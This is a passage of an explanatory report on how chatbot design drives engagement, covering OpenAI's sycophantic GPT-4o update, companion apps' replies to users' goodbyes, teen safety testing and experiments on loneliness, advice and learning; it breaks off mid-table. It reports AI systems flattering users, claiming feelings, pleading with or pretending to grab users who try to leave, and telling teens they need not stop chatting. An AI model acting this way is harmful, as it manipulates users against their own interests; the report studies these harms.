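Six months after that paper, OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructed the events for the *New York Times* from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track ChatGPT use by hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told the reporters that this was controversial at the time. OpenAI's researchers wanted their demonstrations to impress people and didn't see why it mattered whether anyone used them. By April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

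For that month's update, engineers built many candidate versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI picked the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety and A/B tested them on some of its users. Staff came to call the winning version HH. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to return to it daily.

OpenAI says this version combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it generally did.

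Giving users' clicks slightly more weight in the training signal can be enough to make training favor flattering answers over frank ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while clicks score the flattering answer 3 points higher. If clicks make up 20% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.2 points. If they make up 30%, it loses by 0.2.

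Before the release, OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, spent time talking to HH. One member told the *Times* that HH seemed off to the team because it did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway, starting the rollout on 24 April and finishing it the next day. The company expected the change to be fairly subtle and wrote little about it in the release notes.

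Users noticed immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

But the previous version, a late-March update that staff called GG, was sycophantic too. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have undone improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Most users again got GG by default.

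### Code Orange and code red

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking, and some users complained that it was cold. By mid-October, Altman was ready to make ChatGPT friendlier again. He said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company let users choose between personalities such as "candid" and "friendly".

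That same month, Turley declared the "Code Orange". He told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees with access to the company's internal messages. He also wrote, in the *Times*'s paraphrase, that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

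If that paraphrase is accurate, OpenAI's managers believed that a model better for vulnerable users was slowing the company's growth. But the word "safer" may be the journalists' own. Turley may only have meant that people didn't like GPT-5 very much, which could have had many causes.

On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he asked for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including AI agents and advertising. Goldman (2025) presents this as a response to Gemini 3, a strong new model from Google, which had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier. Altman's memo called for better speed, reliability and personalisation, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Newsday. Turley said in a public post, quoted by Stan Ventures, that OpenAI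 wanted to "continue growing" and make ChatGPT "feel even more intuitive and personal".

Much of this would have been good for users. A faster and more reliable chatbot helps almost everyone, and OpenAI briefly put off advertising income to build one. Personalisation is harder to judge, because it could mean remembering a user's allergies or learning how much praise they like.

### Which parts OpenAI has confirmed

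Some of the employees who spoke to the *Times* had the company's approval, while others insisted on anonymity because they feared for their jobs. OpenAI's two post-mortems confirm most of the sequence of events in April, but not the details that would best show a commercial motive.

| Claim | Who has said so |
|---|---|
| Users who tried the April version liked it | OpenAI |
| They were also more likely to return daily | Four unnamed employees |
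| Some expert testers felt that something was off | OpenAI, and an unnamed member of Model Behavior |
| The team set up a Slack channel about the model's sycophancy | Three unnamed employees |
| OpenAI tracks how often people use ChatGPT | Turley, in an interview |
| OpenAI pays attention to whether users return | Hannah Wong, its spokesperson |
| Turley declared a "Code Orange" | Four unnamed employees |
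| Its goals included 5% more daily active users | The *Times*, without saying who described the memo |
| Altman declared a "code red" | News reports of a leaked memo |

A week after the December memo, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said publicly that a big part of the push to improve ChatGPT was speeding up progress in the models' "focus areas" (Fortune, 2025).

The two accounts of April differ on how clearly testers had identified sycophancy as a problem. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. The three employees told the *Times* that Model Behavior had created a channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the testers discussed sycophancy among themselves but mentioned only tone in their formal report. But if the people who approved the release had read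 the channel, OpenAI's account would be misleading.

### Commercial pressure or poor evaluation?

OpenAI blames poor evaluation. It had no test for sycophancy, so its testers had only an impression to weigh against many favourable numbers. The quick reversal fits this explanation.

The other explanation is that commercial pressure decided the matter. If the four employees are right, the version that won the A/B tests was also the one that brought people back most often, and the company's product team was watching that number closely. Earlier that year, according to The Decoder, a leaked strategy paper had described ChatGPT as a "super assistant" that would compete with human interaction. But the paper is evidence of the company's ambition, not of how it made this decision, and nobody has described a meeting in which someone defended HH by saying it would increase use.

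Poor evaluation seems the better explanation for the April release itself. But it raises the question of why OpenAI, which had measured use by the hour since 2023, still had no sycophancy test two years later. Such a test was not hard to imagine, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022 and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy.

OpenAI says people had only recently begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice on a large scale. But Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher there, told the *Times* that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020, OpenAI staff had argued over Replika, a companion app built on the company's technology, whose users had become attached to their chatbots.

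The company's priorities probably affected which tests it built first. A growing business needs usage figures to raise money and plan its spending, so someone will produce them every week. A sycophancy test becomes urgent only after flattery has caused trouble, unless someone senior insists on it earlier. Growth pressure could have influenced the April decision in this way even if nobody argued for growth at the expense of users.

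OpenAI's next decision is harder to attribute to a lack of information. It returned to GG after its chief executive had publicly acknowledged that recent updates were too flattering, accepting a known amount of sycophancy in exchange for other things it wanted. There was a reasonable case for this, since the improvements in mathematics and coding also benefited users, and an even older version would have been worse at many tasks.

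After a study with MIT found that the heaviest users fared worst, OpenAI's safety researchers proposed that ChatGPT encourage people to take breaks during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team for this, and that some colleagues thought the study too small and poorly designed. OpenAI added the feature months later, after reports of users in crisis. The doubts about the study may have been fair, but OpenAI required less evidence for the update that made ChatGPT more flattering, which it released after a brief A/B test.

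### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, let some volunteers try certain versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In its first post-mortem, OpenAI also said it was changing how it used feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

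The promise to stop launches most directly addresses the decision that went wrong in April, but outsiders cannot easily check it, because a launch that OpenAI cancels for this reason may never become public. The release of GPT-5 is somewhat better evidence, since it shows that OpenAI was willing to make its default model less flattering, though the Code Orange followed two months later.

Tests before release also can't catch everything, so it matters how many people look for problems afterwards. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigations team searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress. The company has since begun searching conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that can't keep up with the millions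 of messages it is supposed to go through.

OpenAI has also lost experienced safety staff. Gizmodo reported the departure of Andrea Vallone, who led research on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress, a day after an investigation into the harm to users. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken". He argued that OpenAI releases products and then fixes what goes wrong, and that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures".

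Robinson's criticism covered more than flattery, but it fits the GPT-4o case well. OpenAI caught HH quickly because its flattery was so absurd. A model only slightly too agreeable might have stayed in use for months, as GG did.

### How sycophantic are current models?

Independent tests suggest that OpenAI's models have become safer for people in distress. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the particular condition, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI has since worked on giving its models safety-related context from earlier conversations. It reports that on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, this improved safe responses by 39% in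 suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others.

These scores don't measure sycophancy. A chatbot can respond well to someone who is suicidal and still overpraise another person's business plan, so the improvements don't show how much ChatGPT's newest models flatter people in ordinary conversations.

The evidence on sycophancy is less encouraging. Studies that Shapira and colleagues reviewed in early 2026 found that it persisted even in leading models and tended to increase with model size. Their definition covers only agreement with a user's false belief, while other researchers also count excessive praise, emotional validation and a reluctance to push back. A model could do well on a test of false beliefs by correcting every arithmetic mistake in a business plan, and still praise the idea excessively.

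Even a good average score would not rule out the pattern Williams and colleagues found in 2024, where the model treated 98% of users well but not the other 2%. To detect this pattern, a company would have to test its chatbot with the kinds of users who are most easily led, and give the chatbot the background information about them that it would have in real use.

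## Which design choices keep people talking to chatbots?

A company can lengthen conversations by changing its model's instructions or the app, without retraining the model. Most features that do this also have ordinary uses. Whether a feature helps users or just keeps them talking tends to depend on when it appears and who asked for it.

### Questions, messages and memory

Many chatbots end their answers with a question or an offer, such as "Would you like me to draft that email?" The user can continue with almost no effort by typing "yes". In the earlier example, each exchange took $1 worth of the user's time. If a closing question raised the chance of an idle extra exchange from 50% to 60%, the average conversation would grow from 2 exchanges to 2.5, and the user would lose another 50 cents' worth of time, probably without noticing. A closing question is useful when the user's answer would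 change the advice. A chatbot can help someone with a bad business plan by asking how much of their savings they mean to spend, but offering to design the logo wouldn't help them much.

A chatbot can restart a conversation by messaging the user first. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that Meta was training customisable chatbots to do this. They would follow up within 14 days, only with people who had sent them at least five messages, and would stop if the first follow-up got no reply. These limits spare people who have lost interest, but they also concentrate the messages on those most likely to respond. An unprompted message is useful if the user has asked for a reminder to take their medicine, but one asking how their day went comes at a time that suits the company and may interrupt them.

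Memory raises use mainly by improving the answers. For example, a chatbot that remembers a user's nut allergy can avoid suggesting a cashew recipe months later. Memory also supplies material for personal follow-ups and makes it harder to switch to a rival. OpenAI wrote in its documentation for GPT-4o that a model able to remember its users would be more appealing but also brought "the potential for over-reliance and dependence" (quoted in Elgan, 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*). Memory works best for users when they can see and delete what the company has stored, and when the chatbot brings up past details only if they are relevant.

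### Personas, feelings and streaks

A persona gives a chatbot a name and a character, and often a face and a voice. People can grow fond of a character in a way they don't with a search box, and they come back to see it. Companion apps offer many personas, so a user who tires of one can start on another. PolyBuzz advertises more than 20 million characters.

Personas can be useful. A nervous applicant can rehearse a job interview with a stern fictional manager, and some lonely people find comfort in a companion. But users can become attached to a character that the company is free to change or remove. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) says that users reported something like grief when Replika removed erotic role-play from its app. Character.AI, another companion company, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It told users in *An Update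 on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down unless a buyer who could keep it running came forward.

Claiming to have feelings goes further than having a persona. If a chatbot tells a user it missed them, closing the app starts to feel rude. Such claims are the hardest of these features to defend, because it's difficult to think of a case where they help the user, outside role-play the user has asked for. A chatbot can sympathise with someone about a miserable week without claiming to be lonely.

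A streak counts how many days in a row someone has used a product. People hate to lose a long streak, so they return even when they have nothing to ask. Replika has given users coins for logging in and experience points for chatting. In a language-learning app, a streak can support a habit the user chose, because people learn languages through daily practice, but hardly anyone aims to talk to a chatbot a hundred days in a row. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) mentions a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2026 that lists rewards and notifications among the methods AI companies use to prolong teenagers' use.

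### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

It's usually hard to tell from outside whether a user wanted a conversation to continue. A goodbye makes it fairly clear that they wanted to stop, so De Freitas and colleagues studied goodbyes. They first measured how often users say goodbye to chatbots, and found that they did so in about 12% of conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion, and 23% of those with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. More than half of the longest conversations included a goodbye.

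The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion before sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They ran 200 of these conversations per app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the farewell was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
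| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's main figure, 37.4%, is the average for the first five apps. With Flourish included, it falls to 31.2%.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the companion would suffer (21%), pressed the user for an answer (20%) or hinted at something the user would miss (16%). In 13%, the companion wrote as if it could physically stop the user from leaving, for instance by grabbing their arm. Another 3% ignored the goodbye and continued the conversation.

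The audit can't show whether anyone at these companies designed the replies. Users create many of the characters on these apps, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend may object to a goodbye because that fits the role. Training on engagement could also produce such replies without anyone asking for them. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without objecting. It had no advertisements or paid extras, and its maker is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. But it was also the only one of the six apps built around mental health, so we can't tell from its score which of these differences mattered.

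### Does holding people back pay?

To measure the effect on real people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave each person one of six replies, and they could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how much it would make them want to stop using the app.

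| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply made people write more, but not because they were enjoying themselves. Curiosity kept them talking when the companion said it had one more thing to tell them. Anger also led people to send more messages, though not to stay longer. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it. One person whose arm the chatbot had "grabbed" offered to come back after 8 p.m. Another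 just wrote "weirdo...", and a company that measures engagement by counting messages would have included that reply.

When a chatbot pleaded with people to stay or pretended to grab them, they wanted to quit the app and warn others about it. The "one more thing" reply had neither effect, although it kept people chatting the longest and readers recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. "You're leaving already?", the most common tactic in the audit, didn't measurably increase the wish to quit either. Fear of a bad reputation would therefore push a company towards subtler tactics, but might not stop it from using those.

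The gain from the "one more thing" reply may be smaller than it looks. Suppose an app's average session lasts 20 minutes and users say goodbye in 12% of sessions, as Flourish's users did. The reply would add 82 seconds to each session with a goodbye, or about 10 seconds per session overall, which is less than 1%. If it drove away one user in a hundred, the company would lose more usage time than it gained. Nobody knows whether it would, since the experiment measured what people said they wanted after a single reply. A companion that always has one more thing to say could become tiresome after a few weeks, too late for a short A/B test to detect.

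### Audits of general-purpose chatbots

A dark pattern is a design feature that steers people against their own wishes, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel. *DarkBench* (2025) tested 14 general-purpose models for six conversational dark patterns, including user retention, sycophancy and human-like claims. It used 660 prompts meant to provoke these patterns, some written by people and the rest generated by language models along the same lines. Another AI model judged the answers, and samples of its judgements were checked by hand. About half of the answers contained a dark pattern.

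*DarkBench* used prompts designed to elicit the models' worst behavior, so that figure doesn't show how often people encounter manipulation in ordinary use. The benchmark is more useful for comparing models, though the ones it tested are long out of date.

Its prompts are separate requests, so they can't detect behaviour that builds up over a long conversation. They also don't test whether a company's own protections work. Testing those requires using the actual product for a while, preferably before and after the company changes it, as Common Sense Media did with ChatGPT's version for teenagers.

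### Teenagers

Minors are the hardest case. They have less experience of being flattered or pressured, and companies can't reliably tell which users are minors. The concept of long-term interest is also harder to apply to them, because a 13-year-old's reflective judgement is still developing, and their parents or the adult they become may judge differently.

In August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document permitted the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. According to Reuters, legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, so they were not an accident of training like the GPT-4o update. People familiar with the meetings also told Reuters that Mark Zuckerberg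 had complained to managers that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. This suggests that Meta's leadership disliked caution, though it doesn't show that anyone wrote the rule about children to increase use. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version.

Character.AI went furthest, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by late November and limit them to two hours a day until then. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making stories and videos. The company was by then facing lawsuits from families whose children had died by suicide or harmed themselves. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* links these lawsuits to its later troubles. In its bankruptcy case, Character.AI blamed high costs along with "potential litigation related liabilities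 and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). This doesn't show how much the ban itself cost, but it was probably not the main problem, since under-18s had made up less than a tenth of users by the company's account.

OpenAI chose to keep ChatGPT available to teenagers but change the product for them. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (18 August 2026) describes a version that switches on automatically when users give an age between 13 and 17 or the company's system estimates they are under 18. It includes break reminders, and the model is not supposed to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. Common Sense Media said at the launch that separate versions for minors were the right direction.

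Seven weeks later, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the product had failed in five key areas. According to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers put a set of prompts to ChatGPT in July and early August, then repeated them on the same kinds of accounts after the launch to see what the new version had changed. They sent more than 4,000 prompts in total.

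The chatbot refused explicit sexual role-play and had largely dropped the closing follow-up questions, but it still invited users to keep talking in other ways, even in a crisis. When a tester posed as a teenager developing psychosis, ChatGPT wrote, "You can keep talking with me about what you're noticing." That reply is not obviously wrong on its own, since ending the conversation abruptly could be worse for a teenager who has told nobody else.

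ChatGPT directed the teenager to a trusted adult in 94% of crisis prompts when another person was the possible danger, but rarely did so when the possible danger was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT. When one tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it acknowledged the concern and then replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in conversations that had lasted about 90 minutes.

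OpenAI disputes the findings, saying that much of the testing of parental alerts took place before the parents' and teenagers' accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). This could well explain why testers discussed suicide for up to an hour on new accounts without triggering an alert. Common Sense Media did get alerts on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. It concludes that alerts depend on a long history of such conversations, but those accounts had also had plenty of time to link.

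The objection doesn't apply to the invitations to keep talking, which don't depend on a parent's account. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a TechCrunch report, OpenAI didn't explain how its concerns affected that part of the findings, and didn't answer when asked whether it uses conversation length to evaluate the teen version.

According to OpenAI's own figures, teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT for Teens on average, which is good evidence that most of them are not hooked. Fewer than 2% spend more than three hours on it without a break, although among a million teenagers that could still be close to 20,000. In nearly half of the conversations with a break reminder, the teenager stopped or took a break within five minutes. Many of them might have stopped anyway, so OpenAI would need to compare them with similar teenagers who got no reminder to measure the reminders'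 effect. The figure also leaves out every long conversation in which no reminder appeared.

Common Sense Media also has an interest in this dispute. It campaigns on children's technology, and its testing institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, though it says they have no control over the results. Both sides could settle part of the argument by rerunning the parental alert tests on accounts that had been linked for a week.

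### Should adults get the same defaults?

Elgan, a technology columnist, calls the teen version an "admission of guilt". He argues that it proves OpenAI knows which features make people dependent and how to turn them off, and that the company leaves them on for adults because dependence is profitable.

OpenAI could give adults most of the protections in ChatGPT for Teens, because they are settings, instructions and filters rather than a separate model. But Common Sense Media's test results cast doubt on whether OpenAI knows how to turn the harmful features off. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the group's programme director, Robbie Torney, saying that the chatbot "isn't actually acting that differently" from the earlier one. Profit is also not the only possible motive for making a chatbot warmer, since some users had complained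 that GPT-5 was cold.

The usual reply to Elgan is that adults can choose for themselves. Altman has described OpenAI's principle as "treat adult users like adults". This is a strong argument against imposing all the teen restrictions on everyone. A novelist may need help with a violent scene, and an adult who enjoys romantic role-play and understands what it is doesn't need OpenAI's permission.

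That argument is much weaker when applied to defaults, because adults can change them. If break reminders and a rule against the chatbot claiming to have feelings were on by default, anyone who disliked them could turn them off in a minute. Currently, people who want a less engaging chatbot have to work out for themselves how to get one. Most people never change their settings, so most of OpenAI's users will keep whichever default it picks.

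The case for changing the default is stronger because some teenagers are treated as adults. In Common Sense Media's tests over many days, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately relies on several signals, that a prediction can take up to two weeks, and that users get some extra protection in the meantime. This caution is reasonable because an adult who mentioned being 13 in a story might otherwise lose access to the adult version. But a system that guesses people's ages will always miss some teenagers, and a safer default for everyone would apply to them too.

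OpenAI could find out what adults prefer by having a random group of them try two versions for a month each. Half would start with the teen version's reminders and limits on human-like behaviour, and half with the current settings, before swapping. Everyone would then have to pick one version to keep. They would at least be choosing from experience, and OpenAI could ask them a year later whether they were glad of their choice.

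## What does regular use do to people over time?

The best experiments on regular chatbot use last from a few days to about a month. They have found small effects on people's social lives and hardly any on their mood. The effects on learning are larger and depend heavily on how the chatbot helps. No experiment has run long enough to show what several years of use would do.

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign chatbots to people at random, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the chatbot. Researchers often express that difference in standard deviations, which measure how much people vary. A difference of 0.1 standard deviations is small. If one group is less lonely than another by that much, a randomly chosen person from the first group will be less lonely than a randomly chosen person from the second about 53% of the time.

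### Two weeks without AI

In the most direct test, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who spent at least 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. They randomly assigned each person to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block more than thirty of them. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection, so these were not people looking for a companion.

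The people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also saw more people in person (0.18) and felt better supported (0.10). Mood, general well-being and working hours didn't differ between the groups, though the researchers didn't measure how much work people finished.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI assistants replace small exchanges with other people. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or talked ideas over with colleagues when they would normally have asked a chatbot. If this explanation is right, a chatbot can make people slightly lonelier just by answering questions so conveniently that they stop asking anyone else, even if it never flatters them or objects when they say goodbye.

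The finding needs replication. Participants knew which group they were in, and some may have guessed what the researchers expected. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for abstaining and the one-day group only $5.71, which may be why 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The study included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so it left out those who would miss it most. The researchers had also planned for an effect three times as large, and a difference of 0.10 in a study of this size could fairly easily be due to chance (p = 0.03).

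Two further results are hard to interpret. Heavy daily users gained no more from stopping than light users, which is odd if AI use itself makes people lonely. People with older accounts did gain more, however. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the two groups differed in loneliness by 0.16, yet among participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the change in use did not differ significantly between the groups. Perhaps the people who had abstained kept some of the social habits they had formed.

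### Voice, warmth and memory

Other experiments compare one chatbot with another, so they provide better evidence about the effects of a company's choices. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) announced two studies with the MIT Media Lab. One was the trial that later led OpenAI's safety researchers to propose break reminders.

In that trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

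People with the expressive voice used ChatGPT longest, for 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, but the voice did not seem to make them more dependent. For a given amount of daily use, people with either voice ended up less lonely and less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT than people who typed. The differences were tiny, with coefficients of 0.03 to 0.11 on scales that run from 1 to 4 or 5.

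Comparing people "for a given amount of daily use" can understate the harm of an expressive voice. The voices made people talk longer, and longer use was associated with worse outcomes. If an expressive voice helps people a little per minute but also leads them to talk for more minutes, adjusting for time counts the benefit but leaves out some of the harm. A company deciding whether to add the voice would need to know the total effect.

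Average loneliness fell over the four weeks, but so did the time people spent socialising. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT caused either change.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested warmth more precisely. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions ranging from cold to warm. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday.

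People who had one of the warmer versions felt 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and their inclination to seek AI companionship in future was also about 6 points higher. Moderate warmth had the strongest effect, because the warmest version put some people off. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 commercial and open models for warmth, the typical 2025 model was a little below the level at which attachment peaked.

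This attachment didn't improve people's emotional or social health, or measurably damage it. People who discussed emotional topics with the chatbot for a month did end up with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once, so they may have missed out on a benefit rather than suffered harm. That comparison is less reliable because the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two studies.

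The effect also varied from person to person. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a warm version of the chatbot instead of a distant one, one additional person came to want it more while liking it less. When the chatbot was warm and the conversations were about emotional topics, the estimate was one additional person in every 11. This pattern in people's ratings falls far short of a diagnosis of addiction.

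Memory had surprisingly little effect, though it seems an obvious way to attach users to a product. It had no effect on health in Kirk's trial. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Growing familiarity did more than personalisation to make people feel close to the chatbot and find it useful. Five days is too short to test the effect of a year of accumulated memory.

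Some chatbots do relieve loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and other colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot made people feel less lonely, about as much as talking to another person did. The relief was mostly straight after a conversation. There is longer-term evidence for Flourish, the wellness app that, in De Freitas's study of goodbyes, never pressed users to stay. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial among students at several universities, in which loneliness fell over the semester in both groups but faster among those given the app. The researchers counted everyone assigned to the app, including those who hardly used it, so the result doesn't reflect only the people who liked it.

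### Advice on personal matters

People often act on a chatbot's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed its advice. When the chatbot knew more about them, the share rose from 74% to 78%.

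Following the advice did not make people lastingly happier than a comparison group who had talked to the chatbot about their hobbies. The advice may still be useful, since someone who finally sees a doctor about a mole may be better off without feeling happier. But if three-quarters of people act on a chatbot's advice, its mistakes will have consequences too.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues studied one kind of mistake, taking the user's side in a quarrel. In two of their three experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds of messages.

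| | Belief in being right, compared with a disapproving reply | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, first experiment | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, second experiment | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

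The comparison overstates the effect of flattery alone. In the live chat, Cheng and colleagues instructed one chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat it as the opposite. Some of the difference must come from the critical chatbot making people feel more remorse. The researchers tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval.

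In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. After one conversation about a conflict, the flattered participants were no more inclined to blame the other person and just as able to see that person's side. This suggests that removing the compliments may change little, and that a chatbot has to express disapproval sometimes.

It is also unclear who was right in the real conflicts. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, in which case the flattering chatbot would have served them better. The imagined conflicts provide stronger evidence of harm because outsiders had already judged them, although those outsiders were users of a Reddit forum.

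Over a longer period, flattery seems to change whom people want to consult. The three-week experiment that found slightly lower satisfaction with real-world social life had 1,364 participants, and those given a chatbot had twelve conversations each. People usually prefer to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the flattering chatbot than among users of the neutral one. The flattering chatbot's users also felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. People with few friends were no more susceptible than anyone else.

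The researchers chose topics where approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so a chatbot that mainly flattered people about their poems might have had less effect.

### Learning and skill

A chatbot can help people do a task better but leave them less able to do it later. Bastani and colleagues showed this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and some with a tutoring version that withheld answers and gave hints prepared with teachers. The rest had only their books and notes. All the students then sat an exam without AI.

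| Practised with | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
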